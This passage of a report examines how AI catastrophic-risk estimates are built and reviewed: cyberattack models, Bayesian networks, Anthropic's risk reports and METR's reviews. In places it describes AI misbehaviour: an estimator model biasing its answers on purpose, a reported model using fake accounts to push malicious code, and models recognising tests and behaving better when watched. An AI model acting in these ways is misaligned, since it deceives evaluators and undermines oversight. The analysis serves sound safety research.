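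The expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was a judgement that AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The other was an artefact of the calculation. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team calculates the mean from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

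$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose that without AI, the most likely number of attackers is 20, the range is 10 to 90, and the mean is 30. With AI, the most likely number rises to 22, but the range is only 15 to 35, and the mean is 23. The mean falls even though the most likely number rises, because the second range has no long upper tail. Murray and colleagues report that this happened in their models, where estimates with AI often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those without it. Someone who saw only the final ratio might conclude that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

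The largest increase from the AI of October 2025 was in phishing by amateurs. This is plausible, since AI can write convincing personal emails. But neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the result depends on one of the study's weakest assumptions, that a score on hacking puzzles indicates skill at deceiving people.

The models also assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with better protection. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimate. But the models include only economic damage, and the experts estimated typical values, which may give too little weight to a rare attack that costs far more than the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the models can help people set priorities, so in the terms used for QRA, they claim that the models are useful rather than accurate.

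### AI systems in place of experts

Human experts assessed only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the AI-simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such differences multiply, so if three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is about 37 times too low. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though they were told that it could solve the easier ones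 too.

The nine people's estimates are not a reliable standard either. One person's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because that person overlooked the starting value.

AI forecasters have improved since then. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that by summer 2026 they had nearly caught up with professional forecasters in forecasting contests on Metaculus. The weak performance of a 2025 model is therefore a poor guide to what newer models could do.

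But a forecasting contest needs questions whose answers arrive within months, so it can't show whether people or AI systems are good at estimating disasters that have never happened. Cooke's test questions have the same limitation. Jackson and colleagues also worry that an AI estimator, unlike a human expert, is the same kind of system as the one it assesses, so it may share the blind spots that make that system dangerous. A sufficiently capable estimator might even bias its answers on purpose.

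### Networks that include the defenders

In a Bayesian network, arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of its probabilities for each combination of causes. The SaferAI models are simple networks of this kind. Krystal Jackson and five co-authors propose a broader use in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). They include defensive measures in the network and calculate the probability that a threat crosses a limit, which could then trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

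A small invented network shows how this works. Whether an attack succeeds depends on whether an AI system can write working attack code and whether the defenders have repaired the flaw it exploits:

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Flaw repaired | Flaw not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| AI can write the code | 5% | 40% |
| AI can't write the code | 1% | 10% |

If there is a 60% chance that the AI can write the code and a 70% chance that the defenders have repaired the flaw, the attack has about an 11% chance of success. If a test then shows that the AI can write the code, the chance of success rises to 15.5%. If the limit is 15%, the developer would have to act. If it holds back the system until there is a 90% chance that the defenders have repaired the flaw, the chance of success falls to 8.5%, and the developer can release the system.

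The network shows how each piece of evidence changes the result, and it accounts for better defences. Its main drawback is the number of probabilities it needs. An effect with two yes-or-no causes needs four, but an effect with ten needs 1,024, most of which would have no data behind them. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

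### A risk argument in words

Anthropic, which develops Claude, publishes risk reports in which it argues how large the catastrophic risk from its models is. One such risk is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In 2026, Anthropic broke this risk down into terms, as analysts do in a QRA, but rated them in words instead of numbers.

Unlike a bare verdict of "low risk", this form of argument lets a critic challenge each term separately. But the terms are difficult to combine, because the same words are compatible with very different totals. For example, a developer might say that three things must all go wrong before a disaster happens, and call each of them "unlikely". If the three are independent, a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 1 in 10 gets a total of 1 in 1,000, while a reader who takes it to mean 1 in 100 gets 1 in a million. If one underlying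 problem would cause all three, the first reader's total could be as high as 1 in 10.

Expressing estimates in words avoids implying precision that nobody has. A developer could keep that advantage and be clearer by giving a wide range for each term, like the workbook's bands, and stating which terms might fail together.

### Coverage, dependence and validation

The workbook, the cyberattack models and the networks have common weaknesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes them. Some of the people who built these tools co-wrote the paper, including Krystal Jackson, Malcolm Murray and Anna Katariina Wisakanto.

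A model can include only some of the ways AI could cause a disaster, so many current estimates may be lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can still help a developer decide which safeguard to build first, but it can't show that the total risk is below a limit, because the missing scenarios could push it over, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough, even for cyberattacks. For loss of control, there are no past cases to suggest which scenarios to include.

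Dependence is the twelve bolts problem again. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose that AI will either double each of the four factors in the cyberattack formula or leave it unchanged, with even odds. If the factors are independent, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four double and the damage rises 16-fold. The average increase is

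$$1.5^4 \approx 5.1$$

If the factors all double together or not at all, the chance of a 16-fold rise is 1 in 2, and the average increase is 8.5-fold. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking about the same AI system at every step and by taking all the values in each draw from one expert. Modelling every connection between parameters would be difficult, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. With so little data, modelling each connection might also add as much uncertainty as it removes.

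Validation is the hardest of the three because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. The workshop paper suggests testing parts of a model instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some novices access to an AI system and compare their success at a task with that of novices without it. The result could be checked against the model's estimate for that step, much as the simulator studies checked predictions about reactor crews. This would not test the model's estimates of the number of attackers or the damage.

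Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but all rank the same safeguard first, a developer has some reason to choose it. But results can also agree because they share inputs, as when teams in the benchmark exercises on chemical plants took a failure rate from the same source. Such agreement adds no evidence, and it could also occur among AI risk models that use the same benchmarks, or the same AI system as their expert.

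### Whether to use numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the best-known numbers in this field, which are estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that these estimates rest on personal judgement, because there is no record of similar events to draw on and no well-tested theory like the one used for asteroid impacts. They also argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that the forecaster can judge very small probabilities.

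The last point holds for the same reason that accident-free years are weak evidence of a plant's safety. If one forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.01% chance, and none happens, that outcome is only 1.6 times as likely under the second forecaster's figures. Scores on everyday questions would be even weaker evidence of which forecaster to trust on extinction.

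One reason to estimate risks numerically is that verbal claims are harder to test. Murray and colleagues argue that a claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to prove wrong, whereas a predicted tenfold rise in damage can be compared with the next year's losses. Numbers also let experts see exactly where they disagree. Wisakanto and colleagues add that for the largest disasters, even a probability far below 1% implies a large expected harm, so a rough estimate may be enough to justify precautions. That argument needs care, because it would justify almost any precaution if people could make up the small probability.

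The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving a single probability for an unprecedented event, while the cyberattack models break a familiar kind of crime into parts, some of which researchers can check. The objection is stronger for loss of control than for ransomware, because there are no yearly losses from loss of control to compare with a prediction. It is also stronger when a regulator compares the total estimated risk with a fixed limit than when a developer decides which safeguard to build first. Murray and colleagues hope that their method will eventually support such limits, and cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers can test many of the parts whose failure rates go into that calculation, whereas most of the corresponding figures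 for an AI system would still be based on judgement.

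## Whether graded review could be applied to AI risk estimates

Outsiders already review some estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In each of the four reviews below, METR agreed that the risk was low but found fault with part of Anthropic's case.

| Subject of the review | What METR could use | Main criticism |
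|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Unredacted report, internal documents, interviews | Possible overconfidence about the models' tendencies |
| Automated research, in the February 2026 report | The report and other non-public material | Evidence too weak for the conclusion |
| Misalignment, in the August 2026 report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Evidence far from enough to rule out misalignment |
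| Automated research, in the August 2026 report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | The models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

### What METR could see and what Anthropic could remove

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's staff read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. They also interviewed Anthropic employees and asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions.

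METR graded 16 of Anthropic's claims on the quality of the reasoning and the adequacy of the information. "Sufficient" meant minor problems at most, "non-critical" meant at least one significant problem that did not overturn the report's conclusion, and "critical" meant a problem serious enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. Five claims were graded "non-critical" and none "critical". An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report.

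Anthropic also asked METR to comment on its planned redactions to the public version. METR found them small and mostly reasonable. It recommended summarising some of the redacted information about the differences between Anthropic's models, and Anthropic did so.

METR was more critical of the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field.

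METR's staff wrote one review of the August 2026 report with much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

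Anthropic gave METR more access for the other August section. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks and holding about fifteen interviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

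The public and private versions of that section differed on how close Anthropic was to the threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, only 1.5% below the threshold, and its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. As with the aircraft system whose estimate lay just under its limit, nobody could tell from these figures whether the true value was above or below the threshold.

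Readers can't check this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

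### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

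Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and some of METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, though Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. A bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access.

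METR itself had disclosed the social ties and the building it shares with some AI developers' staff. It says that Anthropic did not pay for the eleven-week assessment and that METR used the free tokens mostly to analyse data. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

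METR's published criticism is some evidence that it does not simply defer to Anthropic. Its agreement with the main conclusion in all four reviews is weaker evidence either way, because both an honest reviewer and a compliant one would agree if the risk was low. The nuclear industry's peer reviewers also come from the industry they review, but that industry has a regulator that can refuse a plant's request. METR has no such power, so its influence depends on how much other people trust it.

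Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, suggests that evaluators could reduce the need for that trust by publishing their evidence and methods. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators aren't lying, but they could assess the judgements for themselves and tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The redactions of November 2026 limit this approach. Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment, but a model's opinion of a report about its own risks can hardly count as independent.

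### A trial grading of the cyberattack models

METR did not take its marks from a fixed list of flaws like the one in the 2014 maturity model. The cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues are convenient for trying out that list, because they produce numbers and the researchers describe their method openly. The table illustrates how one grader applied the list and is not a finding about the models' quality. Its categories come from Rae and colleagues, and the facts behind its marks come from Murray and colleagues' account, except in the row that names another source.

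| Category | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Source material | None found | They name the benchmarks, the catalogue of attack methods and the AI model that played the experts |
| 1.2 Scope and objectives | None found | Economic damage from nine kinds of attack, to help people set priorities |
| 1.3 Methods | None found | They give the formula and explain how they questioned the experts |
| 1.4 Results | None found | They give the change in expected damage for each scenario |
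| 2.1 Source data | Flaw | Scores on hacking tasks stand in for skill at deceiving people |
| 2.2 Omissions | None found | Deaths and other non-economic harm lie outside the scope |
| 2.3 Match with reality | Disputable | They assume that defenders don't respond to new attacks |
| 2.4 Major inaccuracies | Disputable | An AI model assessed eight scenarios, but they compared it with people on only one |
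| 2.5 Internal consistency | None found | They use the same four factors throughout |
| 2.6 Evaluation | Does not apply | They don't judge whether the risk is acceptable |
| 2.7 Conclusions | None found | They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions |
| 2.8 Limitations | None found | They describe weak assumptions and an artefact in the results |
| 2.9 Conduct | Flaw | One expert's figures cut the number of attackers to a third once they had AI, apparently by oversight |
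| 3.1 Selecting data | Disputable | Nine experts gave about 50 estimates each, and nobody tested their calibration |
| 3.2 Processing data | Flaw | The calculated mean can fall when the most likely value rises |
| 3.3 Uncertainty | Disputable | The ranges cover doubt about the inputs but not about the formula |
| 3.4 Recommendations | Disputable | A new AI system can be placed on the benchmark scale, but only until systems solve every task |
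| 4.1 Disputed data | Flaw | Sources differ widely on the damage from cybercrime, as Jackson and colleagues note |
| 4.2 Missing science | Flaw | Nobody knows how well benchmark scores predict success in real attacks |

The lowest flaws are at Level Two, so the assessment is graded Level Two. That grade means nobody should rely on the total, which is much the same as Murray and colleagues' advice. The grade would therefore add little for readers of their paper, but it could help people who had seen only a figure for expected damage in a news story.

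The grade could also change easily. The team could drop the phishing scenarios and ask the expert to correct the oversight, which would remove both definite flaws at Level Two. The models would then reach Level Three or stay at Level Two depending on whether the grader accepted the assumptions about defenders and AI-simulated experts, and reasonable graders could disagree about both.

Another problem is that a less open team might have looked better by leaving out the expert's oversight and the misleading mean, both of which this team reported itself. The 2014 model partly guards against this, because a team that hides its method gets a Level One flaw, but a team could describe its method fully and still omit an embarrassing answer.

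METR's October 2025 review comes close to a published grading of this kind because it marks many claims separately, but it uses METR's own judgement of how much each problem affects the conclusion. The field has no agreed scale yet, and in 2026 Jackson and colleagues listed quality metrics for AI risk models among the open problems.

### Flaws that do not depend on the technology

One argument for using the 2014 model on AI is that many of the flaws it lists concern how people write and reason, so they could occur in an assessment of anything. METR's criticisms support this argument, because several of them match flaws on the list even though METR was not using it.

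| METR's criticism of Anthropic | Closest flaw in the 2014 model | Level | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about "complex" tasks does not specify how complex | Ambiguous conclusions | One | Minor |
| It is unclear which evidence the conclusion depends on most | Effect of assumptions not reported | Two | Minor |
| The argument overlooks a large speed-up short of full automation | Only some causal pathways considered | Two | Significant |
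| The survey was small and its answer options coarse | Too little rigour in using expert opinion | Three | Significant |
| A missing answer counted as a negative one | Calculation error | Three | Significant |

The matches suggest that the list also covers ordinary mistakes in AI reports. The order of the levels fits AI reports less well, since METR rated the Level One flaw minor and both Level Three flaws significant. This may be partly because METR's staff could ask Anthropic what "complex" meant. Members of the public can't, so an ambiguous claim is a bigger obstacle for them than a miscounted answer.

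Dependence between pieces of evidence is another familiar problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that pervasive but still unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and test results. It rates two of these "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Combining four moderate pieces of evidence into a strong one is legitimate if they are independent.

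Suppose that someone starts with even odds on misalignment and that each piece of evidence alone would cut the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If all four are independent, the odds fall to

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{256}$$

or a probability of about 0.4%. If all four rest on one assumption, such as that the tests would have revealed the problem, the probability may still be 20%. A grader who knows the story of the twelve bolts would ask the same question here: what could make all four wrong together?

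The other argument for grading is that each level comes with advice on how the assessment can be used. When METR writes "agree", readers learn what METR thinks of a conclusion, but not whether a company could use the estimate to choose between two safeguards, or whether a regulator could use it to show that the risk is below a legal limit. Advice on use would help readers, especially those who receive an estimate from technical staff and don't know how it was produced.

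Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove, so evaluators should put their effort into producing new evidence instead of checking claims. This seems right about priorities. But ambiguity is a Level One flaw, so a grader could at least mark such claims as unusable and push companies to make more specific ones.

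### Unlisted hazards and uninformative tests

Jackson and colleagues argue that classical risk assessment fits AI poorly because it assumes that people can identify most failures in advance. Reactor analysts can list many possible failures, although they sometimes miss a hazard such as a tsunami. A general-purpose AI system, however, works in open-ended settings, and people may not recognize its mistakes. Even the large MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible and observed risks, contains many overlapping entries. Without a reliable list of hazards, a grader can't know whether an assessment omits something important.

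Rae and colleagues accept that no test can prove a hazard list complete in any industry. Reviewers using their model instead check whether the analysts left out something known and whether readers could tell it was missing. Rae and colleagues also note that Apostolakis approved of leaving software failures out of some assessments because nobody had a valid model of them. An AI developer could likewise estimate the risk from one kind of cyberattack and state that the figure excludes loss of control.

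This reply works for narrow estimates but not for an argument that total risk is low, which depends on the developer having covered everything that matters. Anthropic's August 2026 report makes that step explicit, with "threat modeling is sufficient" as one of its main claims. A grader could judge the reasons for that claim, but a good grade would mean only that nobody had found an important gap.

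AI risk estimates are also hard to review because an AI system, unlike a pump, may recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 behaved badly in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and that newer models behaved better. According to the article, Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models had improved through better training or had recognised that they were being tested.

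A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, that a test would reveal it 90% of the time, and that a safe model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it has the tendency falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%$$

Now suppose that a dangerous model has a 50% chance of recognising the test and behaving well. The test then detects the dangerous tendency only 45% of the time. A pass lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only to about 5.8%, roughly five times what it would be if the model never recognised the test.

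The 2014 model covers this problem because it counts uncertainty about what an observation means as a Level Four flaw. If a developer ignored the possibility, a grader could record an invalid assumption about how easily problems can be detected, which is a Level Two flaw. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists the possibility among its limitations. A grader can therefore check whether a report allows for the problem, but not whether it allows enough.

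### Reports that go out of date or hide their evidence

The models that METR discussed in its November review date from 15 July, and METR published its two reviews of the August 2026 report 14 and 16 weeks later. Such a delay is trivial over a reactor's lifetime, but an AI developer may have a stronger model before the review appears, and old tests may be of little use for assessing it. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 in June. The results were consistent with steady progress, but METR could not use them to put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

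The report can also change during the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR expected the public version to resemble the later one, though not word for word. Graders would have to name the exact version they graded, as METR did, or readers could attach the grade to a text the graders had never seen.

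Nuclear practice suggests two ways to deal with the delay. Reviewers could examine the method once, and after that only the parts that changed. The grade could also lapse when the developer's new model falls outside the range the report was meant to cover. Anthropic's 2025 report defined such a range, and METR checked separately whether Claude Opus 4.1 fell within it. Letting grades lapse keeps old ones from misleading people, but it doesn't make new reviews faster. If new models keep arriving faster than reviewers can assess them, most models will have no current grade.

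Under the 2014 model, citing material that readers can't obtain and giving an incomplete account of the method are both Level One flaws. A developer that redacts sensitive evidence from its public report would therefore stay at Level One however good the analysis was. The rule correctly reflects the reader's position, because someone who can't see the evidence can't tell whether the analysis is good. It can still seem unfair, since some of the missing details could help criminals.

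Graders could deal with redactions by giving two grades, one for the full report and one for the public version. A report might get Level Three in private and Level One in public. The gap between the grades would show how much the public has to take on trust, and the graders could add METR's test of whether each redaction affects the conclusion. The gap would probably have been small for the October 2025 report, because Anthropic removed little and marked each removal, but it would have been large for METR's assessment of November 2026.

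The private grade is only as trustworthy as the people who give it, so this solution makes the dispute over METR's independence more important. It would help if a second group, with different funding and no social ties to the developer, graded the same private report.

### When the missing science outweighs the flaws

The 2014 model tells analysts to repair the lowest flaws first, on the assumption that these usually do the most damage. That assumption may fail for AI. The earlier illustration of the levels assumed that limited knowledge makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of 10. For loss of control, suppose instead that the factor is 10,000. By the same formula, the combined errors are:

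| Error from flaws | Combined error, limited knowledge ×10 | Combined error, limited knowledge ×10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ×1,000 (Level Two) | about 1,500 | 100,000 |
| ×10 (Level Three) | about 26 | about 13,000 |
| ×2 (Level Four) | about 11 | about 10,300 |

In the last column, repairing the worst flaws still makes the error about 7.5 times smaller. But moving from Level Three to Level Four then barely reduces the error, and the finished estimate is useless for comparison with a limit. Only research on how AI systems behave could improve the estimate much, which supports Cotra's view that producing evidence should come before auditing claims.

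A high grade for an AI risk estimate could do harm if a busy reader remembers that a Level Four total counts as roughly accurate but forgets the documented limits. Graders could reduce this danger by printing the uncertainty next to the grade, for example "Level Four, uncertain by a factor of 10,000 either way". They could also refuse to approve a use that needs more precision than the science allows, even if the analysts did their work well.

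This objection applies much less to ordinary cybercrime, where people can count attacks and measure losses. The case for grading is therefore strongest for narrow estimates with some data behind them and weakest for a single probability that AI causes a global catastrophe.

### A test with independent teams and separate graders

The grades could be tested rather than debated in the abstract, using the design of the benchmark exercises on chemical plants. Eight teams could assess the same AI system for the same scenario, such as ransomware attacks on small companies. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would let the teams publish their evidence without asking a developer's permission.

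All the teams would receive the same documents and a precise definition of the harm. They would estimate the total damage and quantities that researchers could measure afterwards, such as how many novices complete a harmless practice task with the system's help. In a second round, the organisers would give every team the same values for basic facts, such as the number of companies at risk. As in ASSURANCE, this would separate disagreement about the facts from disagreement about the method.

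At least three graders from outside the teams would then mark each report against the list of flaws. The organisers would hide the final estimates from them, so that a shocking or comforting figure couldn't influence the grade. Some graders should come from AI evaluation and others from fields such as nuclear safety. If graders with ties to AI developers gave the same reports higher grades than the other graders did, that would be direct evidence on the question Gyges raises.

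The organisers should first check whether the graders agree with one another. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. In the 2014 test, chance would have produced about 60% agreement. At that rate, graders who agreed on 80% of the entries would have a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

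Graders can also agree because they all miss the same flaw. To measure this, the organisers could insert ten known flaws, such as a wrong logic gate or an unstated boundary, into copies of a sound report and count how many each grader finds.

The organisers would mainly compare the teams' grades with their errors on the measurable quantities. With eight teams, the rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could detect only a strong link. With twenty teams, about 0.45 would be enough. Many reports might get the same grade, as seven of the nine assessments did in the 2014 test, so the organisers should also record the number of flaws at each level. They could also check whether better-graded teams gave more similar estimates of the total damage, though nobody could check whether those estimates were right.

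The work would be considerable but not prohibitive. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks. Eight assessments of that size would take about 220 person-weeks, or more than four person-years, though assessing a single cyberattack scenario should take less time than METR's assessment did. Some of the benefit wouldn't depend on the grades, since Rae and colleagues suggest that several assessments of one system by people with different backgrounds may be a good way to learn about its dangers.

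The organisers can check whether graders agree before doing any of this, because the check needs only existing reports. A few graders could mark the cyberattack models and the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report within weeks. If they disagreed widely, developers could choose a lenient grader, and the organisers would need to rewrite the list before paying eight teams to produce anything new.
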